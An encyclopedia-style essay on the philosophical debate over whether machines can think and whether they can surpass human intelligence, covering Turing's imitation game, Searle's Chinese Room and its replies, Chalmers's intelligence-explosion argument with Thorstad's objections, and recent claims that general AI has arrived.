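# Claims that machines cannot think, and that human intelligence is an upper bound

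## The two claims and what they mean

The question of whether a machine could think is older than the electronic computer. René Descartes proposed the use of language as a test for thought in the seventeenth century, and in 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote about what Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the modern debate much of its vocabulary in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Two claims recur in that debate. The no-thinking claim is that machines cannot really think, however well they perform. The upper-bound claim is that no machine can be more intelligent than human beings. People often make both claims together and offer a reason for one as if it supported the other.

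The two claims matter for different reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, moral and legal standing depends partly on inner states of mind. If machines think, then, people may have obligations to them. Whether machines outperform people affects jobs and safety, even if the machines have no inner mental life.

### Performance and thought

In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson separates the empirical questions (will AI match and then surpass people at every task, and will it take over?) from the philosophical question of whether AI will ever truly think or only appear to. Someone can answer yes to all the empirical questions and no to the philosophical one, or the reverse. Aaronson, who gave the talk while working on AI safety at OpenAI, mockingly calls the habit of running them together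 "Justaism". Its followers argue that GPT, the family of models behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" gigantic autocomplete, and that the idea of AI overtaking people is therefore a fantasy. That conclusion doesn't follow, because how a machine produces its output doesn't by itself limit how good the output can get. But good output doesn't settle the philosophical question either, and someone who believes machines cannot think can accept every empirical point Aaronson makes.

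It is easy to imagine a machine that surpasses people without thinking, because narrow examples already exist. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, and hardly anyone believes it thinks. A machine that was just as superior at law, physics and poetry would not obviously have to think either. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself producing perfect written Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding a word. His argument would be just as strong if the answers were better than any native speaker's.

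The idea of a machine that thinks without surpassing human intelligence is just as coherent. Some robot builders aim only for "insect level intelligence", a phrase the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. If insects think, a robot with the same inner workings as an insect would refute the claim that machines cannot think, without challenging the claim that human intelligence is an upper bound.

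How the two claims relate depends on what "intelligent" means. The same encyclopedia defines intelligence as the capacity to think extensively and well. By that definition, a machine that cannot think has no intelligence, so the upper-bound claim follows from the no-thinking claim. But that machine could still outperform every physicist at physics. For the upper-bound claim to rule anything out, "intelligent" has to refer to cognitive performance. Two terms that recur in the debate also refer to performance. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

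### How strong a claim?

Each claim has several versions, some stronger than others, and some of the disagreement arises because people defend one version while their opponents attack another. A speaker may mean any machine, digital computers, systems that learn from data, or only the systems now in use. "Cannot" may mean impossible in principle, infeasible in practice, or not yet done.

Searle denied that running a program is ever enough for thinking, whatever the program or computer. People often cite him for the broader view that no machine can think, but he wrote that brains are machines and that only a machine could think. In Scientific American (1990), he called the question of whether a machine can think completely different from the question of whether it can think just by implementing a program. His argument allows that an artificial brain with the causal powers of a natural one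 could think.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call AGI impossible, and say explicitly that they do not just mean distant or difficult. They argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions that describe a brain's dynamics. They do not claim that a computer would be unable to compute those dynamics if somebody wrote them down. Their claim about what people can measure and model may be right, but it is weaker than a proof that no computer could do what a brain does, and quoting it as such a proof overstates it.

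The weakest claims are about one product on one date. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) reviews a dispute among social scientists who analyse interviews. Jowsey and colleagues gave Microsoft's chatbot Copilot five datasets and asked for a full analysis of each. For one dataset, Copilot returned eight quotations, of which seven were fabricated and one was altered. In the human researchers' paper on the same interviews, 57 of the 60 quotations were verbatim. An open letter with the same lead author and over 400 signatories rejects such tools for a different reason, that generative AI is incapable of making meaning. The trial gives the letter very little support. It records what one product did in September 2024 with one overloaded prompt, and De Paoli argues that smaller portions of text and separate steps would have worked better. A flawless analysis by a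 later model would also give the signatories no reason to retract, because their objection is not about accuracy.

One success is also stronger evidence than many failures, because a machine that does a task refutes any claim that machines can't do it, while even after a thousand failures the next design might succeed. Turing argued that people doubt machines because they have seen thousands of them, each ugly and useless outside its one narrow purpose, and conclude that all machines must be like that. He attributed many of these limits to small storage capacity.

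Verdicts on current systems have become outdated quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as "not close" to passing Turing's test. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) takes it as given that machines now pass. This change in verdict does not affect the conceptual question in the same encyclopedia entry, which is whether we should conclude that a machine that passes has a mind.

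If Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic proved that people can do something no digital computer can, the result would apply to every digital computer anyone ever builds, including those that run language models, but not to other kinds of machines.

### Computers, functions and language models

Turing described what are now called Turing machines in 1936. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into squares, each of them blank or holding one symbol. It reads one square at a time. For every pair of state and symbol, a fixed table determines whether the machine writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. According to the widely accepted Church-Turing thesis, these simple machines can carry out any procedure that a person could follow by rote.

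Some Turing machines are universal. A universal machine can do whatever another Turing machine would do if its tape holds a description of that machine's table. Turing's 1950 example of a table describes a wheel that clicks through three positions unless a lever stops it, and a lamp that lights in one of them. A digital computer with that table in its store can mimic the wheel, and with enough storage and speed it can mimic any machine that moves in distinct steps. All digital computers are therefore equivalent apart from speed and storage, so "no digital computer can think" is a single claim about all of them. The claim covers language models, since they run on digital computers. *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2024) gives a construction for the reverse case, in which a large enough language model simulates a Turing machine with limited space.

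Functionalism is the view that a state counts as mental because of what it does, whatever material it occurs in. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that in turn causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. Neurons fill that role in people, and something else might fill it elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, if so, there is some reason to treat whether digital machines can have minds as an empirical question. Turing had argued that the use of electricity is only a superficial likeness between brains and modern computers, since Babbage's engine was to be entirely mechanical and would still have been a universal digital computer. He thought the likenesses worth looking for were in function. Searle rejects functionalism about minds, holding that the causal powers of the material matter and that a program alone is never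 enough.

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable weights. Developers first train it to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. This is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. In the notation that Landgrebe and Smith use for supervised learning in general, training minimises the average (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the network, xᵢ a passage, yᵢ the token that followed and ℓ the penalty. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this average, using an enormous body of text. To write, the system draws a token according to the network's probabilities, appends it to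 the passage and repeats.

Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model produces whole answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Turing sketched this principle in 1950 when he proposed a "child machine" in which a reward signal makes the preceding behaviour more likely and a punishment signal makes it less likely. He reported having taught one such machine a few things. He also saw that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys very little information per lesson. Next-token prediction avoids this problem because every token of the text supplies a correction.

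### Turing's game and the nine objections

Turing opened his paper with the question "Can machines think?" and replaced it within two pages. He reasoned that answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think", and that if these followed ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he thought absurd. Ordinary usage also favored the claim that machines cannot think. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) quotes the Oxford dictionary of the time, which contrasted a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". Under that definition, the claim is true by the meaning of "machine", so no machine could be evidence against it.

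His substitute, the imitation game, starts from a parlour game. A man (A) and a woman (B) exchange typed messages with an interrogator (C) in another room, so C can't judge by looks or voice. C tries to work out which of them is the woman, while A tries to mislead C and B tries to help. Then a machine takes A's part, and Turing asks whether C will be wrong as often. He varies the players later in the paper, but on the standard reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia defends, the machine has to pass for a human being. C may ask about any subject. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator requests a sonnet, sets a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, which the respondent gives after thirty seconds and gets wrong by a hundred.

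Gonçalves recounts that Turing was content with chess as a testbed until 1949. He turned to conversation after the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi pressed him for a machine that could master language, and critics dismissed chess as rule-bound.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. But his question was whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well in the imitation game, so it concerns what digital computers could do in principle, whatever the date. He did not make doing well in the game a condition of thinking. He considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but replied that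 it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. In a letter of about 1951 he described a thinking machine as "another species of the thinking genus".

The longest part of the paper discusses nine objections, several of which were still being argued decades later. The Stanford Encyclopedia connects the mathematical objection with J. R. Lucas (1961) and Roger Penrose (1989), and Lady Lovelace's objection with Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues (2001), who deny that computers originate anything. *Can machines think efficiently?* (2025) lists the sentence "machines will never be smarter than humans" under the "heads in the sand" objection.

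| Objection | In one line | Later descendant |
|---|---|---|
| Theological | Thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave only to people. | Arguments that a built thing lacks the immaterial mind that thought needs |
| Heads in the sand | Thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope they are impossible. | "Machines will never be smarter than humans", offered as reassurance |
| Mathematical | Every machine has questions it cannot answer, and the human intellect has no such limit. | Lucas's and Penrose's arguments from Gödel's theorem |
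| Consciousness | A machine may write a sonnet, but it feels nothing and does not know that it wrote it. | Searle on symbols without understanding; the open letter on meaning |
| Various disabilities | A machine will never do X: be kind, learn from experience, enjoy strawberries. | Lists of tasks that language models fail, such as the Copilot trial |
| Lady Lovelace's | A machine does only what people know how to order it to do. | Bringsjord and colleagues on origination; the "stochastic parrot" |
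| Continuity of the nervous system | Nerves vary smoothly, so a machine that moves in steps cannot mimic them. | The view that thought needs analogue or living hardware |
| Informality of behaviour | No set of rules covers all human conduct, so people are not machines. | Landgrebe and Smith on behaviour that nobody can model |
| Extra-sensory perception | A telepathic person would give answers that a machine could not match. | None of note; telepathy has no current statistical support |

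Turing's list of objections mixes the two claims. A machine could outdo everyone at everything without refuting the theological objection or the argument from consciousness. The objections about mathematics, disabilities, originality, continuity and informality each deny that a machine could do some particular thing, so a machine that did it should refute the objection, though in practice critics may not be persuaded. Turing noticed that when someone explains how a machine could do X, the critic tends to find the method "rather base", and he concluded that many arguments from disability are disguised forms of the argument from consciousness.

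Of the objections Turing considered, only "heads in the sand" is mainly about humanity's rank. Turing wrote that people like to believe humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and preferably necessarily superior, because then it could never lose its commanding position. He expected this feeling to be strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking most, and thought consolation would be more appropriate than refutation. This offers an explanation of why the upper-bound claim appeals to people, but doesn't show that the claim is false. Turing's only response to the arguments for human superiority was a short reply to the mathematical objection, that for any machine a clever person outwits, there might be a cleverer machine.

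## The view that machines can think and can surpass people

Turing briefly rebutted the idea that people will always be superior to machines, and later writers have argued against it at length. They argue from physics that a machine could think. They also argue, from the limits under which the human brain evolved, that a machine could outperform people whether or not it thinks.

### From physics to thought

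Landgrebe and Smith, who reject the physical argument, set it out in three steps:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical law governs how the brain changes over time. In quantum mechanics, a closed system evolves according to U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H describes the system's energy, t is time and ħ is a constant of nature.
3. A universal quantum computer can simulate any such system as precisely as anyone likes.

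If all three are true, a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Someone who believes that an immaterial mind moves the brain would reject the first or second. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they dispute the third.

That step rests on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer operating "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. He counts a simulation as perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system, even statistically. A computer operates by finite means if only a finite part of it moves at each step, the motion depends only on the state of a finite part, and the rule for the motion has a finite description.

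Deutsch's principle is much stronger than the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns what a person could work out by rote. Turing machines don't satisfy it even in classical physics. A classical pendulum can be in any of a continuum of positions, but a Turing machine has only countably many finite inputs, so it can only approximate the pendulum. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knew in 1985, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It can't compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine can't, but it does some tasks faster.

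The principle is a conjecture. Deutsch compared its status to that of the conservation of energy, in that no single experiment could refute it but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. He saw no contradiction in a world where some physical device computes what no Turing machine can. Quanta Magazine (2015) reported that nobody had deduced even a softer version, which requires only efficient approximation, from the laws of physics. This is partly because physicists lack a theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity. The magazine gave the evaporation of a black hole as an example of a process that computers might be unable to simulate, but this matters here only if thinking also depends on quantum gravity.

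The case for thinking machines can also rest on a weaker claim than the full principle. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) requires only a simulation close enough to reproduce approximate patterns of human behaviour. People can still think when they are feverish or short of sleep, so the brain evidently tolerates some error. Chalmers also points out that if the brain uses a process that no computer can simulate, engineers might build an artificial system that uses the same process. That system would still be a machine, though not a computer in Turing's sense. Neither point answers Landgrebe and Smith's main objection, that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions.

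Even a perfect simulation of a brain might not think. A computer that simulates digestion doesn't digest anything, although one that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. For the physical argument to show that machines can think, thinking must be like addition in this respect. The usual reason for believing that it is like addition is functionalism, the view that a state is a thought because of the function it performs, so that anything that performs the same function has the same thought. Someone who rejects functionalism, as Searle does, can accept all three steps of the argument and still deny that the simulation thinks.

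Chalmers argues for this missing premise, at least for consciousness, with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace all of a woman's neurons, one at a time, with artificial parts that have exactly the same inputs and outputs. Her behaviour never changes, and she keeps saying that she is conscious. Her consciousness either survives, vanishes at a single replacement, or fades along the way. If it vanished suddenly, one tiny component would make the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded, she would at some stage have lost much of her experience while sincerely reporting that everything was normal. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that her consciousness survives.

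This is a plausibility argument, and it assumes that such parts are possible. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers concedes that fading experience is strange but not logically impossible. His view is also weaker than functionalism as most people define it. He thinks consciousness is a further fact beyond the physical facts, and claims only that in our world anything with the right organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of.

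The thought experiment supports the view that some machine could be conscious. It gives much less support to the view that language models are conscious, because they don't copy the organisation of a brain part by part.

### Brains under constraint

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. Evolution could not simply make it bigger, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis and a larger brain needs more food. The brain's components are also slow. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes that neurons peak at about 200 hertz, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 gigahertz, ten million times faster. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, while light in an optical fibre travels more than a million times faster.

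Machines don't share these limits. Engineers can fill a warehouse with processors and connect it to a power station, and they can copy a system once they have trained it.

The speed ratio alone can overstate how much faster a machine would think than a person. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more careful estimate. If a transistor switches a billion times a second, a neuron fires a hundred times a second, and it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing, the machine would think 10,000 times faster than a person and get through a year of thought in under an hour. The supplement adds that the thousand is not a prediction. Nobody knows the right number, and a spreadsheet running on the same chip gains no insight from the chip's speed.

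Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence for this reason, so a faster copy of a mind doesn't count as a more intelligent one. But in his reply he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Speed alone would let such a being do far more than any person, even if a physicist could have taken every step of its reasoning.

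Because of these constraints, evolution never produced a brain the size of a warehouse, so the human brain is poor evidence about what a system that size could do. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher and a critic of Chalmers, said it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers replied that it would be surprising if that minimum were even close to the maximum. This is a reason to expect that intelligence above the human level is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a system that has it.

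A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* objected that a fair comparison would give the machine and the person the same energy and space. Otherwise, the commenter wrote, it is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. The condition is reasonable for comparing efficiency, and on 20 watts people may stay ahead for a long time. But the claim that human intelligence is an upper bound sets no limit on energy or space, so a machine cleverer than everyone would contradict it even if the machine needed more electricity.

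### From human-level AI to systems beyond it

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers turned this into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

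1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the next two. He attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line, meaning that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. He defines intelligence here as behaviour and the disposition to behave in certain ways, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the machines have minds.

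For premise 1, Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation, the close simulation described above. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Perhaps intelligence almost never evolves, and we are the result of extraordinary luck. We would still find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved, because the other planets would have no one to observe them. Chalmers responded by giving the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

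Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but he points out that it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. So the method that best supports premise 1 gives little support to premise 2. Chalmers acknowledges this and looks instead to machine learning and artificial evolution, where engineers can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. His choice looks better now than it did in 2010, since large language models come from machine learning and not from emulation.

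Someone who accepts premise 1 but denies premise 2 must claim either that people are already at or near a peak of possible intelligence, or that the human ability to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible at first, but he lists both as ways to resist the argument.

Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought denying this thesis was perhaps an opponent's most promising move, and in his reply to the commentators he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on it. A small calculation shows how much depends on the thesis. Suppose that, starting from the most intelligent human, each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer. After 49 generations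 the machines are over a hundred times as intelligent as that person, if such a ratio means anything. If instead the gains halve with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than that person.

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

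Thorstad also gives evidence that research gets harder as it goes on. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings. He thinks artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems and not in whoever works on them. Bottlenecks add to the difficulty. If nine-tenths of the processes in an algorithm can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster.

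An audience member at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody that makes a similar point. A teacher better than any existing teacher would also be better at teaching teachers, so there should be a "teaching explosion", but none has happened. Chalmers thinks AI design may differ from teaching, because the capacity of pupils' brains limits what any teacher can do, but he treats the comparison as worth thinking about.

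Thorstad's objections seriously weaken the case for a rapid rise to AI++. They give very little support to the upper-bound claim, which is false as soon as a single AI+ exists. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Even in the example with halving gains, the machines surpass the best human and stay ahead. Anyone defending the upper-bound claim against Chalmers has to dispute premise 1 or premise 2.

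Another objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity that a person and a machine could have more or less of. Chalmers answers that his argument doesn't need it to be. The argument might use programming ability instead, provided that better programmers can build still better programmers and that other abilities people care about increase along with programming ability. He says that how far abilities increase together in machines is a substantive open question.

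### The claim that general intelligence has already arrived

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. In 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it was already here. The co-authors, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, work in machine learning, linguistics and the philosophy of data science. The article, published in Nature as an invited comment rather than a peer-reviewed study, interprets results that other people had obtained.

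Their starting definition of general intelligence is "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California San Diego, they look for breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each. They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

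| Tier | What a system has to do | Met by early 2026, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and not necessary |

The table's last row matters because few people would meet its standard either. Chen and colleagues also say general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike design. They argue that a system that invents facts can still qualify, because people have false memories and cognitive biases. More controversially, they say general intelligence requires neither a body nor the ability to set one's own goals.

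The argument infers a machine's intelligence from its performance, as people do with each other. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the article as saying that nobody looks inside other people's heads to verify that they understand. We infer it from accumulating evidence of their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, because intelligence is the hypothesis that best explains what the person or system does. The philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts that description but says the inference has to consider everything we know about how the output was produced, including that engineers built the system.

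Daniel Story, commenting on the same page, raised a different problem. The article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics say that some human cognitive tasks involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would regard a disembodied alien communicating by radio as intelligent. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but says it would lack general intelligence under the article's own definition because it couldn't do some things humans can do, such as control their movements.

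There are two ways to defend the article, and each has a weakness. The first relies on the word "almost". An alien that could answer any question would do nearly everything on a list of human cognitive tasks, and so would a machine, if the list includes few physical tasks. But the definition gives no method for counting tasks, so the result depends on whether cooking, nursing and repairing a roof are counted separately or together as "motor control". The second defence is that the definition was only a starting point. A passage quoted at Leiter Reports describes refining the concept through cases "from Einstein to aliens to oracles" instead of fixing a definition. That makes the change legitimate, but it also changes the meaning of the conclusion. If the alien is the model, "general intelligence" no longer implies the ability to do almost everything a person can do, and "human-level" is misleading.

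So Story is right about the reply on embodiment, although this doesn't affect the tests of mathematics, language and reasoning. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related objection that the article switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms were interchangeable. Many readers take the second term as a claim about which jobs a machine could take over, and a system could pass every written exam and still be unable to do most of those jobs.

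## The argument that machines handle symbols without understanding

Chen and colleagues infer a machine's intelligence from what it can do. Decades earlier, John Searle (1932–2025) had argued against inferring understanding this way. He claimed that once we know a machine gets its answers by running a program, we have no reason to credit it with understanding, however good the answers are.

### The Chinese Room

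Searle's immediate target was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s. Given a story about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying, a program of this kind could answer "no" when asked whether he ate it, although the story doesn't include this detail. It relied on a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" for the view that such a program literally understands the story and also explains how people understand stories. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

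Searle proposed to test strong AI by imagining that he ran the program himself:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can identify the symbols only by their shapes.
3. They pass in a third batch, with more rules for which shapes to send back in response.
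4. Unknown to him, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program, and the symbols he sends back answers.
5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's.

The people outside also ask him about stories in English, and his answers are as good as the ones he gives in Chinese. But he understands the English stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones. Since he has everything the program could give a computer, Searle concludes that a computer running it doesn't understand Chinese either, at least not because of the program. He puts the computer's understanding at zero, not at a partial level like his own understanding of German.

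Others had imagined a person doing a computer's work before Searle did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Turing wrote in 1948 about a chess program that a person could follow on paper without knowing how to play. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium passing each other binary numbers for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. Searle's version has a single operator, who can say whether he understood anything.

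### The premises

Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, stated the general argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are formal. They operate on symbols by shape alone, which he calls syntax.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, which he calls semantics.
3. Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
4. Therefore, a program alone neither amounts to a mind nor guarantees one.

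The dispute is mostly about whether syntax could be enough for semantics. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, wrote that Searle's denial of this provides 90 per cent of the support for his conclusion. In their view he assumes what he needs to prove, because the researchers he criticises are betting that the right syntax, properly connected to inputs and outputs, produces understanding.

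They offered a parallel. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose a critic had asked a man to wave a magnet about in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory this makes electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves can't be light. The critic is wrong, because the man is making waves of the right kind but moving the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for anyone to see them.

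Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have physical effects that scientists can discover, whereas 0s and 1s, considered as symbols, have no power except to bring about the next step of the program. He considered it a logical truth that syntax isn't enough for semantics. As another example, he imagined that the man in the room gets bored and decides the symbols stand for chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as stock market predictions. Nothing about the symbols makes one interpretation correct, he argued, so they have no meaning of their own.

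This is convincing for marks on paper, but a running computer is also a physical device whose states cause one another. Chalmers made the point with a parody in which recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Searle answered that defenders of strong AI can't appeal to the computer's physical properties, because they say the hardware doesn't matter. But they can say that the material doesn't matter while the pattern of cause and effect does, and any hardware that runs the program must have that pattern. The chess example doesn't show that such a pattern couldn't give a state its meaning. Searle therefore still needs the Chinese room argument to withstand the replies to it.

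### The systems reply

The most common reply is that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, including the man, the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

This assumes that if something inside the man understood Chinese, he would understand it too. Jack Copeland's counterexample is that parts of our brains solve the tensor equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even if we could never solve them ourselves. David Cole argued that the answers don't come from Searle's mind. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply won't describe Searle's height or breakfast. The same program might also answer in Korean, claiming different memories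 and denying any knowledge of Chinese. Cole took this to suggest that any mind that understood the questions would be distinct from the man following the rules. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply.

Searle saw no reason to believe that the man's head contains a second mind that understands Chinese. The part of the man that knows English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. The only evidence that the Chinese part understands is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is over whether right answers are enough. Searle added that a stomach also processes information at some level of description, and nobody thinks it understands anything.

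Neither side has proved its case. The man's ignorance doesn't show that nothing else understands, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote in 1989 that Searle had not adequately answered this point. But the possibility of a second mind is no reason to think one exists. Defenders of the reply need functionalism, or another theory on which running the right program is enough for understanding. The lack of proof is a bigger problem for Searle, because he claimed a "simple and decisive" refutation of strong AI.

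### Robots and simulated brains

Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. They propose putting the computer in a robot that can see hamburgers, pick them up and learn their name as a child does. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this, and the camera only gives him more symbols to process. He also notes that the reply concedes that understanding depends on causal contact with the world as well as on symbol manipulation.

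That concession rules out the claim that Schank's program understood stories just by running, but it doesn't rule out a robot that understands. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who helped develop the computational theory of mind, agreed with Searle that a program alone isn't enough for understanding. But he objected that a little man passing symbols along is the wrong connection between a robot and the world, and that its failure doesn't show that every connection would fail. Many philosophers now think that words and thoughts get their meaning partly from causal links to the things they are about. If they are right, Searle's ignorance of where the symbols come from doesn't settle what the robot's states mean.

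In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering the questions. Searle responds by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces the right answers, but he says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce thoughts.

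The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Searle's evidence has changed. In the original room, he could report that he didn't understand, but now he relies on our sense that plumbing can't understand anything. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that the same reasoning would show that brains don't understand either, since they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that have no meaning in themselves.

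The encyclopedia also combines the room with Chalmers's scenario in which a patient's neurons are gradually replaced with artificial ones. In this version, Searle operates the artificial neurons by radio. To deny that the patient still understands, Searle would have to say that the material makes the difference, and a functionalist would say that it doesn't. The Chinese Room can't settle this disagreement, because people who disagree about the material also disagree about what the room shows.

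### Doing a neural network by hand

Schank's program followed rules that people wrote. Modern language models are neural networks, and some critics think this difference matters. The philosopher Andy Clark agreed with Searle about Schank's program but not about networks, which Clark thought had the flexible internal structure that a mind needs.

Searle answered with the "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who speak only English and act as the nodes and connections in a network. None of them understands Chinese. Churchland and Churchland replied that no single neuron understands English either, although a whole brain does. Searle allowed that a big enough gym might have mental properties that its members lack, but said they wouldn't be due to computation. He argued that one person working through the steps in order can compute anything a parallel network can, and that this person wouldn't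 understand Chinese.

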